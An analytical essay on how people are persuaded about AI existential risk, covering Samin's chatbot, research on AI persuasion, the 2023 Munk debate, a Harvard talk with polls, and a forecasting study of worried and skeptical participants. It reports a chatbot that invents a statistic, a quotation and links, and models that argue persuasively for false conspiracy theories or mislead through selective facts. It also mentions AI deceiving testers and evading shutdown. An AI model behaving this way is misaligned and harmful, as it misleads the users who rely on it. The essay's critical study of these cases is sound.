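Samin's post reports 24 ratings, with an average of 4.46 and a median of 5, on a scale that apparently runs from 0 to 10. The chatbot asks users how helpful a message was, but the labels run from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind", which confuses helpfulness with persuasion. Someone who found an explanation clear but remained unconvinced has no obvious rating to choose, and at least one of the zeros came from a person who already agreed with the chatbot. Users chose whether to leave a rating, so the ratings may not represent the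 views of everyone who used it.

One critic asked the chatbot about expert opinion and received a figure of 69%, a quotation and several links. The links were dead, and neither the figure nor the quotation appeared in the paper the chatbot cited. The critic called the chatbot a "lying propaganda bot".

Samin replied that this was misleading. In the same conversation, the chatbot had said that surveys don't show an overwhelming majority of machine-learning researchers giving extinction even a moderate probability. Samin added that the invented number was close to real survey results, that a note on the page warns about invented links, and that most conversations are about the arguments, not surveys. Another commenter thought Samin had misunderstood the criticism, because nobody had claimed that someone programmed the chatbot to lie.

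Samin's points make deliberate deception unlikely, but a newcomer could still be misled. The critic knew enough to open the paper, but someone who had never heard of these surveys would probably just remember 69%. A warning that links may be invented doesn't cover invented numbers or quotations. AISafety.info retrieves human-written sources, which makes such errors easier to catch, although a model can still summarize a real source wrongly.

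### Means that work for either side

Another commenter asked whether Samin's method worked only for true beliefs, or whether someone could use it to persuade people that vaccines are dangerous. Samin answered that the method depends on being right, because the chatbot makes valid, rigorous arguments. But Samin keeps the instructions secret out of concern that someone could change them to argue for anything.

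The two answers are hard to reconcile, because if the method worked only for true conclusions, a changed version would do little harm. A LessWrong commenter suggested that both could be true if the chatbot uses honest techniques that favor the truth, and someone could alter its code to use dishonest ones instead. This is possible, but while the instructions are secret, outsiders can judge the techniques only from the chatbot's replies.

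The terms "symmetric" and "asymmetric" in this debate come from *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* by Scott Alexander, who also ran the experiment with introductory essays. A means of persuasion is symmetric if it works equally well for anyone. Documentaries are symmetric, because a tobacco company can make one as moving as a health agency's. Logical debate is asymmetric, because under ideal conditions the side that is right can produce better evidence. A movement that relies on symmetric means wins only if it is more skilled at using them than its opponents, for example because it has better filmmakers.

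Alexander sets demanding conditions for a useful debate. The two people must choose to talk, respect each other, stick to one subject, have no audience to impress, and accept that they might be wrong themselves. Alexander compares this to psychotherapy, where a therapist examines the evidence with a patient who believes that everyone hates them, and very occasionally finds that the patient is right.

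A person answering questions on a forum can meet all of these conditions except perhaps the one about an audience. A chatbot instructed to reach a particular conclusion fails the last condition, because no argument can change what it will try to prove. Alexander later had doubts too, and in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* he raised the possibility that on some questions, reasoned debate systematically leads people away from the truth.

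### Does AI persuasion favor the truth?

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. Fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false, so a method that favored the truth should have worked much better when the model argued against them.

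| Model and instructions | Average change in belief when arguing for the theory | When arguing against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | -12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | -12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | -11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | -17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | -25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | -18.5 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the models were about as good at spreading false theories as at debunking them. In the first two experiments, people also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. GPT-5.2 was the exception among the newer models. When told to promote a theory, it usually argued against it or refused, and belief fell by 14 points.

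These results change how we should read *Just the facts*. Evidence may well be what persuades people, but they can't easily tell during a conversation whether that evidence is real or invented.

Some results also favored debunking. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor. A second conversation that corrected the model's false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. Telling the model to be accurate made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting theories, without significantly weakening its debunking.

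Part of that reduction came from conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory. When it did argue for one using mostly accurate claims, it still increased belief somewhat by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Samin says the team worked hard to make its chatbot's arguments correct and valid, but a chatbot can still mislead through its choice of facts, even if every statement is correct. It could accurately describe the cases in which models deceived their testers without mentioning how little these reveal about future systems. A chatbot that reassures people could also use accurate statements to mislead them in the opposite direction.

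Persuasion on political questions shows a similar pattern. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In one experiment, the humans were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who argued for positions on British policy that they had helped choose and researched in advance. The AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than the debaters did.

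The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Across the groups in these experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of the partner's claims were false.

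Several people complained about the long replies from Samin's chatbot. One said they got a wall of text in answer to a short question, and Samin said the team hadn't found a way to make the replies short but still valid. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that the length could make the chatbot more persuasive even if readers can't follow or check everything it says, which is a reason to keep replies short when the goal is teaching.

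The AI's effect on people's opinions also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9, by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again five to ten months later. The effect of the conspiracy conversations faded much less, but those researchers followed up after only two months, and people may hear more competing arguments about policy than about an old conspiracy theory.

### Testing a chatbot as a teacher

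One commenter on Samin's post wondered whether language models would do better at convincing people that AI is no great risk. This would be worth testing, but even a clear result wouldn't show which side is right. Costello and colleagues knew that most of the theories in their study were false, so they could see that the instruction to be accurate gave the true side an advantage. Nobody knows whether a capable system would seek power, so the same check isn't possible here. One side might win only because the chatbot's training data contained better essays for it.

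Another commenter suggested using the Existential Risk Observatory's before-and-after survey. That would improve on voluntary ratings, but a chatbot that made up its statistics could still score very well.

A better test would compare three chatbots that use the same model. One would argue that AI is an existential risk, one would argue that it isn't, and one would explain the arguments and main objections without trying to change the person's conclusion. Researchers would randomly assign newcomers to talk to one of the chatbots or to discuss an unrelated topic. A month later, the newcomers would explain one argument and one objection in their own words. The researchers would also check the chatbots' claims and ask both skeptics and researchers who are worried about AI risk to look for misleading omissions.

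The third chatbot would have to work out what each objection means before answering it. Suppose someone writes, "AI is just a tool." They may think a trained system can't pursue a goal, or they may accept that it can but expect people to remain in control. The chatbot could ask which they mean, then either explain how training works or give the best reasons for and against that expectation.

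## A public debate and a book talk with polls before and after

Speakers in a hall have to choose arguments for the whole audience, whereas a chatbot can reply to each person's objection. At two public events, audience members gave their views before and after. In June 2023, four AI researchers debated in Toronto whether AI research threatens humanity's existence, and slightly fewer people thought it did afterward. In March 2026, the co-author of a book about AI and extinction spoke at Harvard University, and the audience's estimates of the danger rose. Both polls measured belief, and the Harvard poll also measured confidence, but neither tested whether people could state the arguments.

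### A swing of about three points

Munk Debates, a Canadian series, has its audience vote on a motion before and after each debate, and the side that gains votes wins. The motion in its *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on machine learning, and Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, argued for it. Yann LeCun, who shared the same award and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute.

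At the start, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed. 92% said the debate might change their minds.

According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automatic summary of the recording, the voting page failed during the closing vote, so the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, asked for a show of hands. He called the debate a draw for the time being and promised to email everyone a ballot.

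The final tally was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates now lists this as a swing of 3 points to the skeptics, while Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gives 4. Rounding can explain the difference. If support fell from 67.4% to 63.6%, the drop of 3.8 points rounds to 4, but subtracting the rounded percentages gives 3. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a LessWrong post by Karl von Wendt, also includes an early figure of 61% support, which the official tally replaced.

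Who voted matters more than the exact number. Nobody seems to have published how many people returned the emailed ballot. If 2,000 people voted at the start and 500 replied by email, chance alone could move the result by about four points in either direction, even if those 500 were a random sample of the audience. They probably weren't, since filling in a ballot the next day takes some interest. In the EA Forum comments on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, an attendee who couldn't load the page advised against giving the final vote much weight.

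When Munk Debates (2023) shared an article about the result, it wrote that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. But the vote measured only the net change, and more people may have switched. In an audience of 1,000, support would fall from 670 to 640 if 30 people switched to the skeptics and nobody switched the other way. It would also fall to 640 if 200 people switched to the skeptics and 170 switched away from them, which would mean 37% of the audience had changed sides.

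A commenter on the EA Forum pointed out that the larger side has more people to lose. If about 9% of each side had switched, the motion would have lost six points and gained three, and that net loss of three points is the swing that Munk Debates reported. The skeptics could therefore have won without being more persuasive than their opponents.

### What the four debaters argued

Griffiths interviewed each debater beforehand, and The Hub (2023) published the transcripts. Tegmark described three ways that AI could wipe people out. A system could relentlessly pursue a goal that doesn't match ours, much as people have driven species extinct by cutting down rainforest for money. Someone could use AI to kill as many people as possible. Or companies, armies and governments that let people make decisions could lose out to those that let AI decide, until humans are neither in control nor needed.

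Bengio mainly argued that once very powerful AI is easy to get, someone will almost certainly misuse it. He also appealed to instrumental convergence, arguing that a system that needs to survive has a reason to control its surroundings, including the people in them. He didn't know when such systems would arrive, but thought even 20 years would leave little time to prepare.

LeCun expected superhuman AI to come eventually and treated its safety as an engineering problem. He compared worrying about it now to demanding safe turbojets in 1930, before the technology was ready. He said developers would start with systems much less intelligent than people, test them in isolation and improve them step by step. He argued that the desire to dominate comes from our evolution as a social species, not from intelligence, so machines needn't have it. He also expected well-meaning people to have more powerful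 AI than criminals do, and said developers wouldn't build superhuman systems if they couldn't make them safe.

Mitchell described current systems as tools without desires, and said that people readily imagine goals in anything that uses language. News reports had claimed that GPT-4 lied to a human worker it hired to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out bots. Mitchell looked into the case and found that a person had suggested much of the plan and typed everything in. She considered malicious use the only plausible route to catastrophe, but thought society had too many layers of protection for it to succeed.

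On stage, Mitchell also argued that a machine smarter than people in every respect would understand what they really wanted. The standard reply is that a system can understand what people want and still pursue something else. Tegmark came close to making this reply when he argued that greater intelligence would only have made Hitler more dangerous, but a commenter on von Wendt's post thought Tegmark and Bengio had missed the chance to answer Mitchell directly. Newcomers could easily have remembered the remark about Hitler without seeing which argument it was meant to answer.

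The two skeptics also disagreed with each other. Mitchell thought superhuman AI was too far off to take seriously, whereas LeCun expected it and thought people would keep it under control. Progress since 2023 has weakened Mitchell's argument about timing much more than LeCun's argument about control. The vote didn't separate the two positions, so it can't show which one the audience found convincing.

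### Talking past each other

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agrees with Bengio and Tegmark, identified five ways in which the two sides talked past each other.

The first source of confusion was whether to count future safety work when judging the danger. LeCun saw no existential threat because he expected people to solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to recognize the threat so that they would solve it. Byrnes compared this to fire. Fires rarely spread through modern cities, so an observer may conclude that the danger is small, but a fire chief has to treat it as serious because fire codes and crews are what keep it small. Byrnes thought this caused only some of the confusion.

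Second, all four debaters kept returning to how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether language models would lead to it, although the motion mentioned neither. Byrnes noted that if astronomers saw a giant meteor due to hit Earth in a hundred years, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. Third, both sides chose arguments partly for the mood they created. Fourth, both sides slipped into discussing policy, as if believing in a danger meant supporting a particular law. Fifth, Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as misinformation and bias, but whether it does is a separate question from whether the threat is real.

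Byrnes's list would be useful to a teacher because it separates questions that newcomers often treat as one. For example, someone could believe that very capable AI is 50 years away, that it could well cause a catastrophe, and that governments should do nothing about it yet.

But clearing up these confusions wouldn't have produced agreement. LeCun's prediction that nobody would build an unsafe system contradicts two of Carlsmith's premises: that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and that people have strong incentives to go ahead. Byrnes traced most of his disagreement with LeCun to a technical question. LeCun believed he knew roughly how to design an obedient AI with human-level abilities, but Byrnes thought the design would produce one that pursued its own interests.

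The motion also caused confusion. *Munk Debate on AI*, a short LessWrong post, notes that Tegmark claimed only that the risk was "not zero percent", while LeCun called it "negligible". Two people who both put the risk at 1% could therefore vote on opposite sides. According to Video Highlight, the audience heard near the end that even a small chance of disaster should count as an existential threat. Anyone who accepted this could switch to supporting the motion without becoming more worried.

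Von Wendt, who does outreach about AI risk and already knew the arguments, still misunderstood one of the speakers. Von Wendt summarized the debaters' positions in a table that gave Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected this in the comments, explaining that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. A newcomer who made the same mistake would have believed that one of the world's best-known AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe as high as 50%.

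Viewers also disagreed about who had argued well. Von Wendt, who admitted to being "heavily biased", thought the skeptics had offered little more than familiar rules of thumb, such as the idea that people have always feared new technology. A commenter who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe thought both sides relied on such rules, citing Tegmark's point that weapons have become steadily more destructive. This commenter thought Bengio was the best of the four debaters and Tegmark was poor, and found the debate shallow but generally fine as an introduction.

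### An hour with Nate Soares

At the Harvard event, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, talked for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and helps direct its science education, questioned him for about 35 minutes. Kestin had collected objections beforehand from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better at interpreting human values than earlier kinds of AI. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

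In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report an anonymous survey in which attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after the event.

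The average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher range afterward, 6 chose a lower one and 54 didn't change. If the 35 who moved had been equally likely to go up or down, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 5,000 tries. The paper's abstract emphasizes the median, which rose from 50% to 70%. This rise is much larger than the rise in the average because the median could only jump from one midpoint to the next.

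| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 |

The table leaves out the only person who had heard nothing at all about the arguments.

### Who moved, and why

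Kestin and Soares conclude that an event like this can meaningfully change how people see the risk, especially newcomers. The data fit that conclusion, but there were only 15 newcomers, and they had already heard a little. In a group that small, a result of 60% is compatible with a true share from about one-third to five-sixths. People with moderate familiarity moved nearly as much on average (10 points, compared with 12 for newcomers), so the clearest difference is between these two groups and the people who already knew a great deal.

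The familiarity ratings are also uncertain because the survey asked for them only after the event. Someone who had just heard a striking argument for the first time might decide that they had known only "a little" before, while someone with the same initial knowledge who heard nothing surprising might rate themselves higher. This could produce part of the pattern in the table.

The result for experts is based on two people, who both moved down. If each had been equally likely to move up or down, both would have moved down a quarter of the time. Kestin and Soares call the evidence weak, but suggest that experts may have been better able to follow the objections raised in the conversation. A simpler explanation is that experts had already heard most of what was said, since eight of the ten didn't change their answers.

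Hardly any skeptics were in the Harvard audience. These people had chosen to attend a talk on why AI might kill everyone, and before it began, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only about six people didn't agree, too few to show how the talk affects people who reject the arguments. In earlier surveys with the same wording, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed.

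There was no control group. Because the second survey came so soon after the first, outside news probably had little influence, but demand effects could have had a large one. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to give higher estimates, and that anonymous answers reduce this pressure but don't eliminate it. Such pressure would probably affect newcomers most, since they have no settled view to defend. Their larger shift could therefore reflect persuasion, politeness, or both.

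Another 40 people answered only the first survey and 24 answered only the second. If people who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to leave or ignore the second survey, the rise among the 89 who answered both would be larger than the rise across the whole audience.

Finally, the speaker and the moderator wrote the study, and the speaker had co-written the book under discussion. They disclose most of these limits, and there is no sign that they misreported anything. But they chose the questions, and an independent researcher might have included one that could embarrass the speaker, such as whether the audience could name a serious objection to the book.

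### Surer after an hour

People also rated their confidence in their estimates from 1 to 5. The average rose from 2.72 to 3.02, and the share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Confidence rose most among the 15 people with little familiarity, by 0.80 points on average.

People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs and felt clearer about them. But the correlation was only 0.29, and people swayed by a speaker's fluency would show the same pattern.

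The rise could be a good sign among newcomers. Some may not have known at the start how AI could cause extinction, so any number they chose was a guess. If they then learned the main steps and weighed them, they had better reasons for their answer, high or low, and could reasonably feel surer of it.

It could also mean that they had heard one side from someone who explains it well. Soares could reply each time Kestin raised an objection, and a newcomer who hears several objections answered in a row may assume that none remain. Confidence was a poor guide to learning for Muller's physics students, and Kestin worked on the 2019 Harvard study that found students' sense of how much they had learned was similarly unreliable.

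Learning more about a question that divides experts can also be a good reason to become less sure. For example, a woman might arrive fairly confident that the risk is between 20% and 40%. She then learns that a system could hide its goals during testing, which worries her, and that training on human writing might make alignment easier, which reassures her. She might choose the same range again, but with less confidence. Seven people in the audience became less confident, and some of them may have learned the most.

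The wording of the scale adds to the difficulty, because its top point was "Completely confident (firm, unchangeable view)", and no teacher should want newcomers to reach an unchangeable view in an hour. A follow-up question could have separated the possible explanations by asking people for the best reason to think their own estimate was wrong. If those who became more confident could give one, their confidence would be easier to trust.

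### What a contest and a conversation can teach

The two polls don't show that conversations work better than debates. In Toronto, someone whose estimate rose from 30% to 90% might have voted for the motion both times, while at Harvard the same change would have counted as a large rise. The Toronto audience also heard two experts argue against the motion.

The debate's main advantage for teaching was that people heard the objections from researchers who believed them and could defend them after a reply. When Bengio pointed out that LeCun was proposing solutions to a problem LeCun didn't consider an existential threat, LeCun could respond. At Harvard, Kestin could raise an objection and press the point, but it wasn't his job to win the argument, and nobody on stage held the opposing view.

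A debate also discourages speakers from admitting that their opponents are partly right. Before the debate, Griffiths asked all four speakers which opposing argument they took most seriously. Mitchell named malicious use. LeCun said he had thought a lot about how to design AI safely, and that current language models would be unsafe if scaling them up could produce human-level intelligence, which he doubted. Tegmark and Bengio talked about growing concern and regulation without naming an argument against their own view. Newcomers can learn from these answers how much each side is willing to concede, which they can't learn from a vote on a motion.

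Other people in Toronto were also dissatisfied with debates. Now Playing Toronto's *Our First Public Undebate* (2023) advertised an event for six days after the debate. Its organizers argued that contests with a winner and a loser tend to polarize people. Bengio turned to writing, which let him answer each objection separately and at the length it needed. Two days after the debate he published *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a list of replies to objections, where he wrote that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

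A conversation gives a speaker time to connect the steps of an argument, which is difficult in a six-minute opening statement. An event with a real opponent could keep this advantage if the moderator gave a worried researcher and a skeptic ten minutes each, then asked each to restate the other's argument until the other accepted the summary. The two would then discuss which premise they disagree about. An hour or so is enough to find that premise but probably not to resolve the disagreement, and even much longer exchanges between experts may not resolve it.

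Testing what the audience learned would take little extra work. Organizers could give a randomly chosen half of the audience a short test on the arguments as they arrive, and give the other half the same test at the end. The first half would be the control group, and nobody would see the questions twice. With 180 people, this design could reliably detect a rise from 40% to about 61% in the share who pass. The organizers would need to collect tests from nearly everyone in the second group, including those who leave early, and have paper copies ready in case the voting page fails.

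## Long discussion between worried experts and skeptical forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI risk and 11 who were skeptical, and had them spend eight weeks in April and May 2023 working out why they disagreed. By the end, each group could describe the other's arguments fairly well, but their forecasts were still far apart.

### The tournament that came first

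The project followed the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers between June and October 2022. Some were experts on these dangers, and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records of predicting events, mostly in geopolitics and no more than about two years ahead. The tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, but neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

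Some readers blamed the format. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Others suspected that the experts had spent too long talking to people who agreed with them. If either explanation was right, more time with good opponents should have brought the two sides closer.

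### Eight weeks of argument

The skeptics in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament and given good reasons. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the project, recommended many of them.

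The skeptics first read a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. Both groups then argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

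| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the skeptics' arguments. Only one mentioned something that could have come from the discussion, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Some skeptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them, and the group's average fell slightly even though its median rose.

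The study defined a catastrophe narrowly, as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. It didn't count a permanent AI takeover that left a few billion people alive and reasonably prosperous. One worried participant lowered their forecast because they had come to expect that kind of takeover instead. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, and otherwise agreed with the worried group, thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome of some kind.

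The definition explains only part of the gap. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median worried participant said 32% and the median skeptic said 1%.

### Questions that would change a forecast

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's forecast. Nearly all the cruxes they considered would have an answer by 2030. The group came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising. For each of these, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if the answer were "yes".

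Rosenberg and colleagues scored each crux by how much of a person's uncertainty the answer would remove on average, compared with learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if not, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. Learning the answer would remove only about 2% of her uncertainty on average. The best questions for the worried group scored about the same.

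| Question, to be answered by 2030 | Median score, worried group | Median score, skeptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 2.43% | 0% |
| Will two major powers declare war on each other and fight for at least a year? | 2.04% | 0% |
| Will evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
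| Will the tournament's median superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Will top superforecasters be over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100? | 0% | 0.45% |

Each group's top question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this was more than simple deference, because if people whose reasoning you trust have become worried by 2030, they have probably seen evidence that would worry you too. But the two groups rarely trusted each other's judgment. Of the nine skeptics who considered the question about alignment researchers, seven said the answer wouldn't affect their forecasts at all. A teacher is unlikely to persuade such a skeptic by telling them what these researchers believe.

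Some popular talking points didn't matter to the median person in either group. One was whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year. Another was whether four peer-reviewed papers would show AI models pursuing instrumentally useful goals. One worried participant thought this would be easy to demonstrate anyway.

### One crux worked through

The question about evaluators brought the groups closer together than any other. It asked whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organization would find all three abilities by the end of 2030. The researchers illustrate it with a skeptic and a worried participant, whom they call Blake and Yael.

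| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (worried) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Forecast after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Forecast after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael currently disagree by 22.7 percentage points. A "yes" would widen the gap to 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly move. A "no" would narrow it to 19.2 points. Combining their forecasts gives a "yes" a chance of about 22.2%, so the gap they should expect is:

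0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The best crux in the study would therefore bring this pair about one point closer, mainly by reassuring Yael if nothing alarming turned up. (Rosenberg and colleagues say 1.2 points, apparently because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then apply the result to the gap.)

Blake is unusually hard to move on this question. A "yes" would raise the median skeptic's estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but that skeptic saw only a 1% chance of a "yes". Very low forecasts also limit how far people can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later be at 1%, because that possibility alone would put their current forecast above 0.1%.

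People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. The worried participants mostly said that new AI policies would make little difference to them, yet they most often gave policy attention as their reason for lowering their forecasts. They also forecast the chance of catastrophe if AI were to kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Their median forecast was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour, which was lower than where they had started.

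### Could each side describe the other's view?

At the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. This study comes closer to measuring understanding than any other AI risk study described so far.

The skeptics' own case had six main points:

- Many things would have to go wrong in a short time.
- Killing everyone is hard.
- Theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples.
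- There isn't enough evidence that AI systems will want to harm large numbers of people.
- People will probably solve the problems of alignment and control.
- 2100 is too soon.

The worried group's summary of this case included the first three points and a version of the fifth, that people have controlled other dangerous technologies. It did not list the other two separately.

The skeptics summarized the worried group's arguments at least as well. They mentioned rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence, developers' incentives to be careless and the weakness of historical comparisons, all of which the worried group had listed. Blake, who put the risk at 0.20%, even wrote from the other side's point of view that skeptics had no convincing reply to instrumental convergence. But the skeptics' summary left out one of the worried group's main arguments, that many things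 would have to go right for humanity to survive.

These lists show what each group could say collectively. The researchers sorted the answers themselves and didn't score individuals, so some participants may have understood much less than the lists suggest. Naming an argument is also easier than explaining it, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. A stricter test would be to mix skeptics' summaries of the worried case with summaries by people who believe it, and ask worried readers to tell them apart.

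Nobody tested the participants' understanding of the arguments at the start, either. The skeptics had already discussed AI risk for months and got their places partly by explaining their views well, so they may have understood them before the project began. The lists do show that people can describe the case for worry fairly and still put the risk at a fraction of 1%.

### Why so little changed

This casts some doubt on Field's suggestion that skepticism stems mainly from unfamiliarity with the alignment literature. These skeptics had read some of it, questioned experts about it and argued over it for weeks. Rosenberg and colleagues call their results "moderate evidence" against the idea that the groups disagreed because they hadn't engaged with each other. The low scores of the cruxes suggest that different expectations about the years to 2030 don't explain much of the disagreement either.

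A more promising explanation is that the two sides start from opposite defaults. One worried participant, Teshi, pointed out that skeptics tend to list what must go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried people tend to list what must go right for it to survive. Suppose both sides agree that five independent things matter and that each has an even chance of going well. The risk of extinction is about 3% if all five must go wrong to cause it, but about 97% if all five must go right to prevent it. Carlsmith's six premises list what must go wrong, so a teacher who presents them should explain that some worried people reject that way of setting up the question.

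The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The worried participants were willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The skeptics thought such arguments usually fail in a complicated world, and preferred to start from how quickly things have changed in the past. Each side knew that its own method sometimes goes wrong, but discussing AI gave neither much reason to switch.

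Much of the dispute is about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The skeptics thought some important tasks would still need people, and that robotics and adoption would lag behind.

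The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the skeptics putting the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI at 30% and the worried group putting it at 40%. This is partly because the question was broader and also counted a severe fall in human well-being. Even so, the skeptics placed most of the danger after 2100, while the worried group placed nearly all of it before then.

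The institute also made changes of opinion less likely by choosing skeptics who had stayed below 1% through a tournament designed to persuade them. This probably excluded anyone easy to convince, so the result is a poor guide to how newcomers, or even ordinary skeptics, would respond.

Finally, the participants had little new evidence to share, and nobody will know the answer to the main question for decades. Scientists who collaborate with their opponents can at least run experiments together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scientists who had collaborated this way reported that beliefs had shifted, and 24% reported that they hadn't. About 41% gave more complicated answers, such as that they now knew when each side's theory held. The participants in the AI project may have learned something similar about their disagreement.

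### Who has been more accurate since?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. One of these outcomes was an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

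Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts were even more overoptimistic than the superforecasters about cheap green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individuals in both groups were also no more accurate than a simple forecast of no change, which gives some support to the skeptics' habit of expecting slow change.

More recent evidence on AI is less favorable to the superforecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed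 that by July. Most forecasters were right, though, that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

Some of the most worried forecasters, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, and they later revised that estimate to about 75%.

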